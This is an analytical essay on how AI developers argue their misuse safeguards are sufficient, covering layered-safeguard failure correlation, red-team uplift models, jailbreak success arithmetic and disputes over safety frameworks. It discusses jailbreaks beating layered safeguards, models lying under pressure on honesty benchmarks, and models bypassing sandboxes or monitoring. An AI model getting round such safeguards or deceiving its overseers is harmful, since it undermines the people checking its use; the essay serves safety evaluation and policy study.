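Meta released the model Muse Spark in April 2026 and later assessed a version called Muse Spark Contemplating under its current policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* states that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology. With safeguards, Meta rates the residual risk "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

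This is clearer than Google's "acceptable", because Meta grades the risk both before and after the safeguards. The two grades show that the release depended on safeguards to reduce the risk in chemistry and biology. How reassuring the result is depends on what Meta means by "moderate", and "or lower" means the remaining risk could be anywhere below that level.

Meta supports the second grade by saying that it used the same safeguards it had validated for the original Muse Spark. Reusing them makes sense if the two versions are similarly capable and the protection is mostly outside the model. It makes less sense for refusals, which a new version can get wrong even if the old one didn't. Meta also publishes a scorecard for the new version, with a selection of tests of what it refuses and how it tends to behave.

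The rating applies to a chat service inside Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta can monitor that service, block answers and close accounts. The rating would not apply if Meta released the model's weights.

Meta also delayed the launch of a Muse model, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is some evidence that Meta's safety work can affect a launch date. But outsiders can't learn anything about Meta's standard from the delay without knowing which result fell short and what had improved by the time the model was released.

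### xAI's numerical pass marks

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 set two conditions for deployment that an outsider could, in principle, catch it failing. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted" requests. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when it is under pressure. Meta uses MASK too, and lists it under loss of control.

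xAI's one-in-20 limit is precise, but how strict it is depends almost entirely on which requests xAI tests. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult cyber jailbreak prompts, so it would fail on those, while a much less careful model might easily pass on a list of blunt, undisguised requests. The limit also stays the same regardless of the model's capability, although one answer in 20 matters more when it comes from a stronger model.

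The MASK condition is very lenient. A model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would meet it, and a developer could hardly rely on such a model to report its own actions honestly.

The same month, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) identified biology as the company's area of highest concern and described safeguards that make the model refuse requests likely to lead to foreseeable harm, especially requests that lower the barriers to weapons or cyberattacks. It reported results for both xAI's consumer apps and its interface for businesses, which is useful because the same model can have different protections in different products.

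A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covered refusals, worrying tendencies and abilities with both harmless and harmful uses, all tested on a near-final version of the model. xAI concluded that the model posed a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. By April 2026 the company was working under the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control, and the model's abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI has since released Grok 4.7.

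### How the published cases compare

| Model | Threshold finding | Tests of safeguards | Remaining risk | Reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Could not rule out the critical level for weapons | Described, without weapons results | No level stated | Internal safety case |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No critical level reached, cyber alert set off | Described, without results | "Acceptable" | No critical level reached |
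| Gemini 4 Argon | Could not rule out approaching two critical levels and one tracked level | Published for cyber and weapons misuse | "Safe to use" | New safeguards match the new capabilities |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology | Refusal scorecard, and validation on the original Muse Spark | "Moderate or lower" | Proven safeguards reduce the risk |
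| Grok 4 Fast | Abilities tested, no threshold in the overall verdict | Refusal tests | "Low" | Low overall risk |

Google's record suggests that a company can publish test results without explaining its decision. It published far more for Argon than for Deep Think, but a reader would struggle to tell from either document what result would have stopped the release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an article on eight public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, makes the related point that the evidence that matters most for a decision can stay inside the company even as these documents make a model publicly accountable. xAI's mark of one in 20 is crude, but it identifies a result that should stop a release. Google could do the same for its launch thresholds, and Meta for its grades, by publishing the test scores that separate a pass from a fail.

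## How can several layers of protection add up to one claim?

Even if Google and Meta published the score that each of their safeguards has to reach, readers wouldn't know how much risk remains when all the safeguards work together. Developers seldom rely on only one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. If each of these stops most attacks, together they may stop nearly all of them, but that depends on facts that separate tests do not reveal.

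### Layers that fail together

Suppose a product has three safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attempts to get dangerous help. If their failures are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one is no likelier than any other to get past the next, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts get through all three. If instead an attempt that beats one safeguard has a 50% chance of beating each of the other two, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, get through. Each safeguard alone still stops 90% of attempts, so separate tests would give the same results in both cases.

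The gap widens when attackers keep trying. Over 50 tries, attackers have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once if the safeguards fail independently (1 − 0.999^50) and about a 72% chance if their failures are linked in this way (1 − 0.975^50).

For two safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula. If the safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of inputs, the share that both miss is

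p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When ρ is zero, only the simple product remains. When each safeguard misses 10% and ρ is 0.44, both miss about 5%, five times as much as the product suggests.

A correlation of that size is realistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent with tools might propose, including 560 that a safeguard should block. Two AI judges, language models that rule on each proposed action, each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they both missed 5.2%. An action that got past one judge therefore had about an even chance of getting past the other.

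Yang also paired an AI judge with fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and the judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. So the pairing with the weaker partner worked much better. However, Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

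Safeguards are more likely to fail together when they share training data or a design. Anthropic's original weapons classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, learned from the same written rules, so a dangerous topic missing from the rules would probably get past both. An identity check doesn't read the conversation, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past it. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models are more correlated when the models are more capable.

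In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten cases if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI models and tentatively concluded that these share many of the conditions in which they could fail. A developer may therefore gain more from a mediocre safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the rest than from a better one that fails in the same circumstances. For example, Yang found that extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's own misses by a fifth but did not reduce the number of dangerous actions that got past the rules and three AI judges combined.

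*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". AI developers have adopted the term but publish little evidence that their own layers are independent.

### Why the whole system needs its own test

Alotaibi and Ahmed show why measuring the correlation and putting it into the formula may not be enough. Testers who attack each safeguard separately learn which harmful requests can get past each one, perhaps with very different wording, but the formula requires knowing whether the same input gets past both. A real attacker also faces the whole system, in which one safeguard can alter what the next one receives.

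Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around an old, small open model and attacked them automatically. The strongest, a separate model that checks prompts and answers, blocked almost everything in the main experiment, so they also tested the other six without it. Judging by attacks on each of the six alone, 47.3% of harmful requests would get past all of them. When they attacked the six together, 57.3% got through. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so adding the other five reduced the figure by about 7 percentage points instead of the expected 17.

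The full set of seven safeguards also refused more harmless requests than expected, 83% rather than the 60% estimated from the separate tests. Some of the safeguards changed the model's instructions or its input, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

The exact figures probably don't apply to products such as Claude or ChatGPT, whose safeguards are much stronger. But the lesson about testing should still hold, because commercial safeguards also act on one another's inputs and outputs. The results also depended heavily on the attack. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of requests in the main experiment, but 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a different kind of attack that took far less computing. Researchers have already defeated some layered systems by attacking them as a whole.

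### What limits an attacker's tries

The 50-try calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Suppose one failed attempt in five leads to a ban. If 2.5% of attempts get through, the chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.975 × 0.2), or about 11%, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make. An attacker who can open ten accounts has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.886^10), almost the same as with 50 tries and no bans. Account bans therefore reduce the risk much only if identity checks keep banned people from returning.

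Delay matters most when an attacker needs a lot of help. At a 2.5% success rate, a jailbreak takes 40 tries on average. A novice who needs 20 answers would need about 800 tries if every answer required a new jailbreak. If the first success revealed a universal jailbreak, the novice would need only about 40 tries plus 19 further questions. This is why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4. Delay also gives a developer time to find and fix a weakness, if someone is looking for it.

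A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, but a developer can't account for this simply by scaling down the success rate. An answer with 60% of the detail might be useless, or it might contain the one fact the novice lacked. Small errors can still add up over a long project. If a plan depends on ten answers and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. These errors protect the public only if the novice can't recognise the wrong answers and ask again.

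### Separate routes add up

This arithmetic covers a single route to harm, where each layer reduces the risk because an attacker has to get past all of them. Any additional route, such as stealing the model weights, increases the total risk because an attacker needs only one route to succeed.

Anthropic listed seven routes to lasting help from Opus 4, called six of them unlikely, and gave a figure only for the other. Suppose each route has a 5% chance of giving a malicious person such help in a given year. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one succeeding is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. It is about 7% if each route has a 1% chance, and 52% if each has a 10% chance. Someone could reasonably call a route unlikely at any of these levels, so a reader can't tell from that word alone whether the combined chance is small or more than half.

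Correlation has the opposite effect here, lowering the chance that at least one route opens. If a single event, such as a company-wide security failure, opened all seven routes, that chance would stay at 5%. If no two routes ever opened in the same year, it would be 35%. If the routes were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q₇), where each q is the chance that one route opens. A developer needs an estimate of each q to use this formula.

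### The UK institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests safeguards for several developers and has published advice on how to get from evidence to a decision. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, which attackers they must withstand, and what the developer is assuming. A ban on malicious cyberattacks in a usage policy, for instance, becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from getting the model to carry them out.
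2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some keep the other protections working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for instance through red-teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it or review what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
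5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification.

UK AISI also recommends showing the justification to relevant outsiders and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary. Its paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template that developers can fill in.

OpenAI's public case for Astra does not reach the fifth step, and the principles include no method for getting from the evidence to a decision. They allow evidence about individual safeguards and about the whole system, but have no rule for combining the two. They also exclude security against theft of the model, so a developer that followed all five steps would still have to add the risk from stolen weights.

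### Turning red-team hours into expected harm

Three months after the principles came out, researchers at the institute, Redwood Research (an AI safety nonprofit) and elsewhere published a method for the missing step. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer has to show that the safeguarded model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. According to UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to find safeguard measurements that could be tied to a level of risk and so to a decision.

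The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests, which it keeps from the people building the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get answers to as many of the requests as they can, in any order. The developer pays them for success and chooses people with no shares in the company, so they have no financial reason to hold back. Graders compare each answer with an unprotected model's answer. The result is a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they got answered in a given number of hours.

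Enforcing bans during red-teaming would leave red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their score whenever the system would have banned them. To find out how much time to add, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks. This avoids much of the difficulty with multiplying success rates, because red-teamers attack most of the safeguards together and the developer expresses the effect of bans in the same unit, time.

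The developer then puts the result into an uplift model, which compares the expected harm with the protected assistant against the expected harm with no assistant. For either case, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist. The integral is the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one, evidently by mistake.)

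Safeguards enter through the time they cost. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice makes the same progress as with an unprotected assistant but takes longer, and some novices give up before getting that far. The number of attempts stays the same, so the safeguards lower the risk by making more attempts fail.

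Only two of the inputs come mainly from tests of safeguards:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get requests past the safeguards | Measured by red-teamers, then extrapolated |
| Time cost of a ban | Measured by a separate team, with expert adjustments for illegal methods |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
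| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert estimate |
| Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| How long novices persist | Expert estimate |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert estimate |

### A worked run

Here is an example of the model with invented numbers. Experts expect 20 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each successful one. A novice makes two useful requests a day, and red-teamers find that getting each request past the safeguards takes half a day. A day's progress therefore takes two days, so after four months with the protected assistant, a novice has got as far as they would have in two months with the unprotected one.

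| How long the novice persists | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 26 | 560 | 140 |

The unprotected assistant adds 534 expected deaths a year (560 − 26) and the protected one adds 114 (140 − 26), so the safeguards remove about 79% of the added risk. The developer could release the model if it had set its limit at 150, but not if it had set it at 100.

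The same red-team result gives very different estimates of expected deaths depending on the guessed number of attempts. With five attempts a year, the protected assistant adds about 29 expected deaths. With 100, it adds 570. The 79% reduction stays the same because the number of attempts and the damage from each affect both assistants equally. A developer therefore needs fewer guesses to defend a claim about how much of the danger its safeguards remove than a claim about how much danger remains. But the 79% depends on experts' estimates of novices' patience and chances of success, and it doesn't establish whether the remaining 21% is acceptable.

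### What can break the estimate

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, though they believe a developer can make all of them conservative. They assume, for example, that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks and that the assistant affects risk only through time. These assumptions suit a long weapons project much better than a cyberattack that a capable model can finish in a day. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open question, and they warn that if a kind of harm has many routes, it is difficult to write a set of requests that represents them all.

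A public jailbreak would quickly make the red-team measurements out of date. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. They checked this period by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak that no one could fix. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices still needed time to finish their projects, so restricting access within a month would be soon enough. They chose the one-month period arbitrarily, and the three-month result depended on their inputs.

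The complete safety case depends on three claims. The first is that the assistant can add serious risk only through the pathway the developer studied. The second is that risk through that pathway stays below the limit if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place. Clymer and colleagues focus mostly on the second. Their evidence for the third is the developer's own commitments and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But safeguards can also lapse without an outsider, as Anthropic's did for eleven months on contractor traffic. A developer using this method would need to check continually that its safeguards are running on every product, and would have to count any gap as a period without protection.

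### Should the claim be a number?

Anthropic set no numerical target for Opus 4 because it lacked solid statistics, and that lack is a serious objection to the whole method. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks from which to calculate a base rate, and experts who have never seen such an attack may all be wrong in the same direction. A figure such as 114 deaths a year can also make a guess look like a measurement. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and warn that if developers choose cautious values for every parameter, the results may raise so many false alarms that they burden companies unnecessarily.

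Very small risks are especially hard to demonstrate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. With 20 attempts a year, each attempt would need a chance of success below about one in 200 million. If testers see no successes in n trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/n, so showing this directly would take around 600 million failed trials. No developer can run that many, so any claim to meet such a limit would depend mostly on modelling. Critics of safety cases in other industries worry that claims like this give false assurance.

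A developer can instead make a qualitative argument that explains the routes to harm, the obstacles on each route, and why the developer expects those obstacles to hold. The developer can then include evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, such as a biologist's view of where novices get stuck. Buhl and colleagues consider safety cases well suited to subjective claims, such as the claim that safeguards are sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, because people can challenge each step of the argument.

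But a qualitative conclusion is hard to prove wrong. Under a template framework from METR, a developer determines whether a risk is unacceptable by considering its evaluations, its threat modelling, the scale and probability of the harm, and "appropriate safety margins", so no particular result would show that it had broken the rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, asked in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for risk thresholds that include specific, quantitative measures and are reviewed by third parties. It also stressed that uncertainty often calls for greater caution. On that view, the lack of a base rate is a reason to demand stronger safeguards, and a developer should still state how much risk it thinks remains.

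The objection to false precision is much weaker against a range than against a single number. In the worked example, a developer could publish the measured half-day per request, the estimate of five to 100 attempts a year, and the resulting range of 29 to 570 added deaths. Experts who thought 100 attempts far too many could argue for a lower figure, and everyone could see how much the conclusion would change, which would not be possible if the developer said only that the risk is low. A range this wide might also extend both above and below the developer's limit, in which case the evidence would not settle whether the safeguards are sufficient.

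## Should the pass mark for safeguards be fixed before the capability is found?

An estimate that a release would add between 29 and 570 deaths a year helps a developer decide only if the developer has a limit to compare it with. A developer that chooses the limit after seeing the estimate can always choose one that its model meets. Fixing acceptance criteria before anyone knows what the model can do would prevent this, but developers have found that some criteria they wrote early were wrong.

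### The case for deciding early

By the time a developer has a finished model, it has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and each week of delay helps its rivals. OpenAI reported that meeting its new security standards after the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The people who judge whether safeguards are sufficient know these consequences, which puts pressure on them to approve release. They can still refuse, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but someone who writes the criteria two years earlier, with no product to delay, feels much less of that pressure.

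The pressure would matter little if the criteria were precise. A phrase like "sufficiently minimize" can describe many levels of protection, and people who have spent months building safeguards will tend to read it with those safeguards in mind, even if they are honest. Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 standard meant "significant obstacles" when it already had a model and classifiers to judge. That interpretation may be correct, but nobody can know whether the company would have chosen it if its classifiers had been much better or worse.

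Outsiders don't see a company's internal deliberations. If the company first publishes its criterion for sufficient safeguards alongside the test result, readers can check that the two match, but not whether the company chose the criterion to fit the result. Fixing the criterion early but keeping it private may constrain the company's own staff, but outsiders can't check the result against it.

This argument requires the developer to make a public statement that some possible test result would contradict, and to make it before knowing what its model needs. The statement doesn't have to include a number, and it could still be lenient, as xAI's limit on lying was. A company can also promise too much while the promise is still easy to keep. In 2026, when pausing might have become expensive, Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause if protections weren't ready.

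### The case for deciding later

Two early criteria did not work as planned in the first year of Anthropic's policy. One was a set of placeholder tasks, named in the 2023 policy, for testing whether a model could work autonomously. A year later Anthropic had tasks that it considered a stronger test, and it used them even though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first. Using the placeholder tasks would have been safer for compliance but, by Anthropic's account, would have measured the model less well.

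The policy also mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that a model would stay below a threshold even after much more scaling. Anthropic found that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions, and rewrote the policy to reflect this. It concluded from the year's experience that its policies needed more flexibility, and that it needed a better way to track whether it followed them.

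Both criteria concerned tests of capability. Criteria for safeguards may go out of date faster, because attackers adapt to each defence. OpenAI's beta framework fixed a pass mark in advance, the "medium" score, but OpenAI later abandoned it along with the flawed method behind it. Keeping the mark for consistency would have been worse.

A pass mark that is too strict holds back a model that defenders could have used, while one that is too lenient gives the company a reason to stop looking for weaknesses once the model has passed.

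These are good reasons to revise criteria, but a company can revise only a criterion it has already stated. They also apply to some criteria much more than others. Nobody in 2023 could have known which jailbreaks a model would face in 2026, or what refusal rate would be adequate against them. But a company can decide years ahead which thieves its security must keep out, or how long a known dangerous jailbreak may go unfixed. Those choices depend mostly on how much risk the company will tolerate, and the prospect of a profitable launch might change that tolerance.

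### What the existing rules require

OpenAI fixes the warning scores for its automated capability tests in advance. It also commits to identifying a way to measure each safeguard and "an efficacy threshold", but it does this while choosing safeguards for a particular deployment, so it can set that threshold after it has found the capability. It promises to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It doesn't promise to publish the efficacy thresholds, and the system card for Astra contains none, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose them before or after it saw the results.

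Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to specify evidence in advance, but only for the period after release. For Opus 4, the company specified the kind of evidence it would watch for but did not set a pass mark.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further on paper. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set out in their frameworks how they will decide whether each systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models) is acceptable. Normally they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explain and justify how they will use them to decide. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including about how well their safeguards work.

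A signatory therefore has to write down its method before applying it to a model. But it chooses its own criteria, and a capability tier only identifies when a model becomes dangerous. A signatory could define its tiers carefully and still say very little about how strong the safeguards must be at each one.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, included an ASL-3 security standard that listed the thieves the company did not have to keep out. The only insiders it explicitly listed were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced it on 14 May and extended the list to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

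Anthropic may have realised it could not meet the insider requirement in time and narrowed the standard to match the safeguards it had. Or it may have learned from detailed security planning that its old wording committed it to more than it had intended. The dates fit both explanations. Anthropic had also promised in version 2.1 to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards, so it expected to revise part of its policy at about this time.

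In its public log, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision", which is debatable. A skilled engineer who already works with a company's systems is among the people best placed to steal a model, and is hard to guard against. Anthropic could reply that the standard mainly addresses people with basic training who want a weapon, and that few of them have an accomplice on its technical staff. If so, the change removed a difficult piece of security work and added only a little risk. But under the argument for early criteria, a company shouldn't make this kind of judgment a week before a launch.

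The early standard still did some good. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison alongside version 2.2, so anyone could see what it had removed. If Anthropic had first published its security standard in late May, the standard would already have left out sophisticated insiders, and nobody outside the company would have known that it had once intended to defend against them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

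In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, and the dispute was over safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, enough to carry out a whole cyberattack without human direction.

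The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in which OpenAI describes each threshold's risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The autonomy condition is in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

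The Midas Project's interpretation is more natural, since a reader who wants to know what OpenAI must do will look in the column of requirements. OpenAI's is still defensible because the column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific". If the risk exists only when a model is autonomous, the safeguards have nothing to prevent in a less autonomous one.

The two interpretations differ less in practice than they seem to. The framework's appendix lists several claims that can establish adequate protection against misalignment, including that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have accepted the requirement and met it by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Under either interpretation, the company needs good evidence about autonomy. The Midas Project's interpretation would require OpenAI to present that evidence as part of its case for the safeguards,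 while OpenAI's would let it conclude that it didn't need to make the case.

OpenAI's interpretation also makes the safeguard requirement depend on long-range autonomy, a capability that the company was still learning to measure. The framework places it among the "Research Categories", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and rigorous tests. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model is High, it treats the model as High. If it applied the same caution to autonomy, it would require the safeguards until its tests could rule autonomy out.

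OpenAI had published this table ten months before the release, so the dispute is evidence that writing a criterion early is not enough. Someone has to test the wording against likely cases, such as a model with strong hacking skills and uncertain autonomy, before a launch depends on it. The table was still in force in mid-November.

### The Critical standard that OpenAI had not written

Critics can dispute even a vague criterion, but OpenAI's April 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for Critical capability in cybersecurity. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model came near that level.

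OpenAI did write in the framework that its approach would need to hold up against malicious people inside or outside the company, and against a misaligned model. When Astra approached the threshold in August 2026, the company filled in the rest of the standard through blog posts.

| Question | Framework of April 2025 | OpenAI's posts of August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stop? | Further development | Astra work that fell short of new security rules, and some large training runs |
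| What allows it to resume? | OpenAI specifies safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard | OpenAI puts new safety and security requirements in place |
| Where is the standard? | In an update expected before any model reaches Critical | In the posts |

OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the word "halt", but its actions suggest that it understood the rule as stopping whatever fell short of its new controls and allowing the rest. On 7 August it introduced stricter controls "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely", which implies that development would continue. Axios reported that the company would "slow down" Astra's development, as the framework required, although the framework's word is "halt". In September OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts" of the work.

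Even the two-week training pause is uncertain evidence that the Critical rule led to a halt. According to OpenAI's September account, the pause came after the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to harden the training systems. The company might have paused even without the rule.

OpenAI could argue that the rule did not yet apply, because the framework ties the halt to the Critical threshold and, until 1 September, the company had found only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. By then it had published several requirements, some specific enough for an auditor to check. These included a 30-minute limit for resolving the most serious alarms and a requirement that no single compromised task or supporting service should give access to the internet or other internal networks. This defence is reasonable but limited, and in August OpenAI did more than the framework strictly required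 for a model that might be Critical.

If the rule applies only after a formal finding, however, it can rarely force a halt, because the company decides when to make the finding. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical four days later, in the same post where it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It may have needed that long to gather the evidence. But under this interpretation, any developer could avoid a halt by declaring that a model needed safeguards only once they were ready.

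OpenAI announced many of its security rules for training before it made the Critical finding, but it published the requirements for release together with its verdict that Astra met them. The safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened critical systems, and "rapidly detect and contain" serious harm from the model's own unauthorized actions. An outsider could not have used either phrase to predict whether OpenAI would approve the release.

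### Provisional criteria, outside criteria and fixed tests

A developer can publish criteria early, label them provisional, and change them openly. Anthropic comes closest to this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog going back to the first version, from September 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold because readers had pointed out that the old wording could be read two ways. Developers should deal with ambiguities like the one in OpenAI's table in the same way. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, but a review may not change the text.

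Dated revisions make a late change visible but don't prevent it. A developer could add a rule that stricter criteria take effect immediately, while looser ones apply only to models whose training starts afterwards. Under that rule, Opus 4 would have had to meet the March 2025 security standard. Anthropic could have delayed the model, strengthened its defences against insiders, or publicly explained why it was making an exception. The rule would need exceptions because it would sometimes hold a company to a mistaken criterion, like the scaling buffer, but a public exception is much easier to judge than a new definition. Anthropic made similar admissions in 2024, when it listed where it had fallen short of its policy and argued that the risk was minimal.

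An outside body could set the criteria instead, as states have done by treaty for categories of nuclear material. The body would have no product of its own awaiting release, and it would impose the same delay on every company. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. The last would allow training or deployment to be blocked when a model's abilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests.

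Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, which InfoCom notes is shorter than the period he proposes for the law. This is probably because a company waiting alone falls behind its rivals, while a legal minimum would slow them all. The gap suggests that even a company that favours strict criteria will set itself looser ones than it thinks everybody should meet.

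On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards under which developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It conceded that interpreting the standards would take judgment. A shared standard that only requires "sufficient" safeguards still lets each company decide what "sufficient" means.

Outside criteria also have weaknesses. Regulators would depend on developers for most of what they know about an unreleased model, and a legal limit is slow to change once attackers have found a way around the tests behind it. Some politicians think no safeguards could be enough for the most powerful systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.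 His ban would leave no pass mark to set for those systems.

A developer that can't yet defend a particular score could still commit to a test. Before it finishes training a model, it would announce what kinds of attack it will commission, who will carry them out, how many hours they will have, and which earlier model it will use for comparison. It would also promise to publish the result, whatever it was. The developer wouldn't have to guess years ahead what refusal rate a future model will need. But it could no longer switch to an easier test, or change the comparison to make the new model look better, as thezvi complained Google had done with Gemini 4 Argon.

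The commitment should specify the test procedure but not the exact prompts, because old attacks become less informative as developers train newer models to resist them. Giving fresh, well-paid attackers a fixed number of hours would remain a fair test for longer. The developer could still declare any result sufficient, but readers could compare its decisions. If it accepted 27 hours of work per jailbreak for one model and ten hours for a more dangerous one, it would have to explain why.

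The developer could set the pass mark after it knows roughly what the model can do but before it sees how the safeguards perform. OpenAI had 25 days between announcing that Astra might be Critical and judging the safeguards sufficient. Its framework already calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and OpenAI could have published those thresholds in August, leaving out any that would help an attacker.

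## Does it matter that rival models already carry the same risk?

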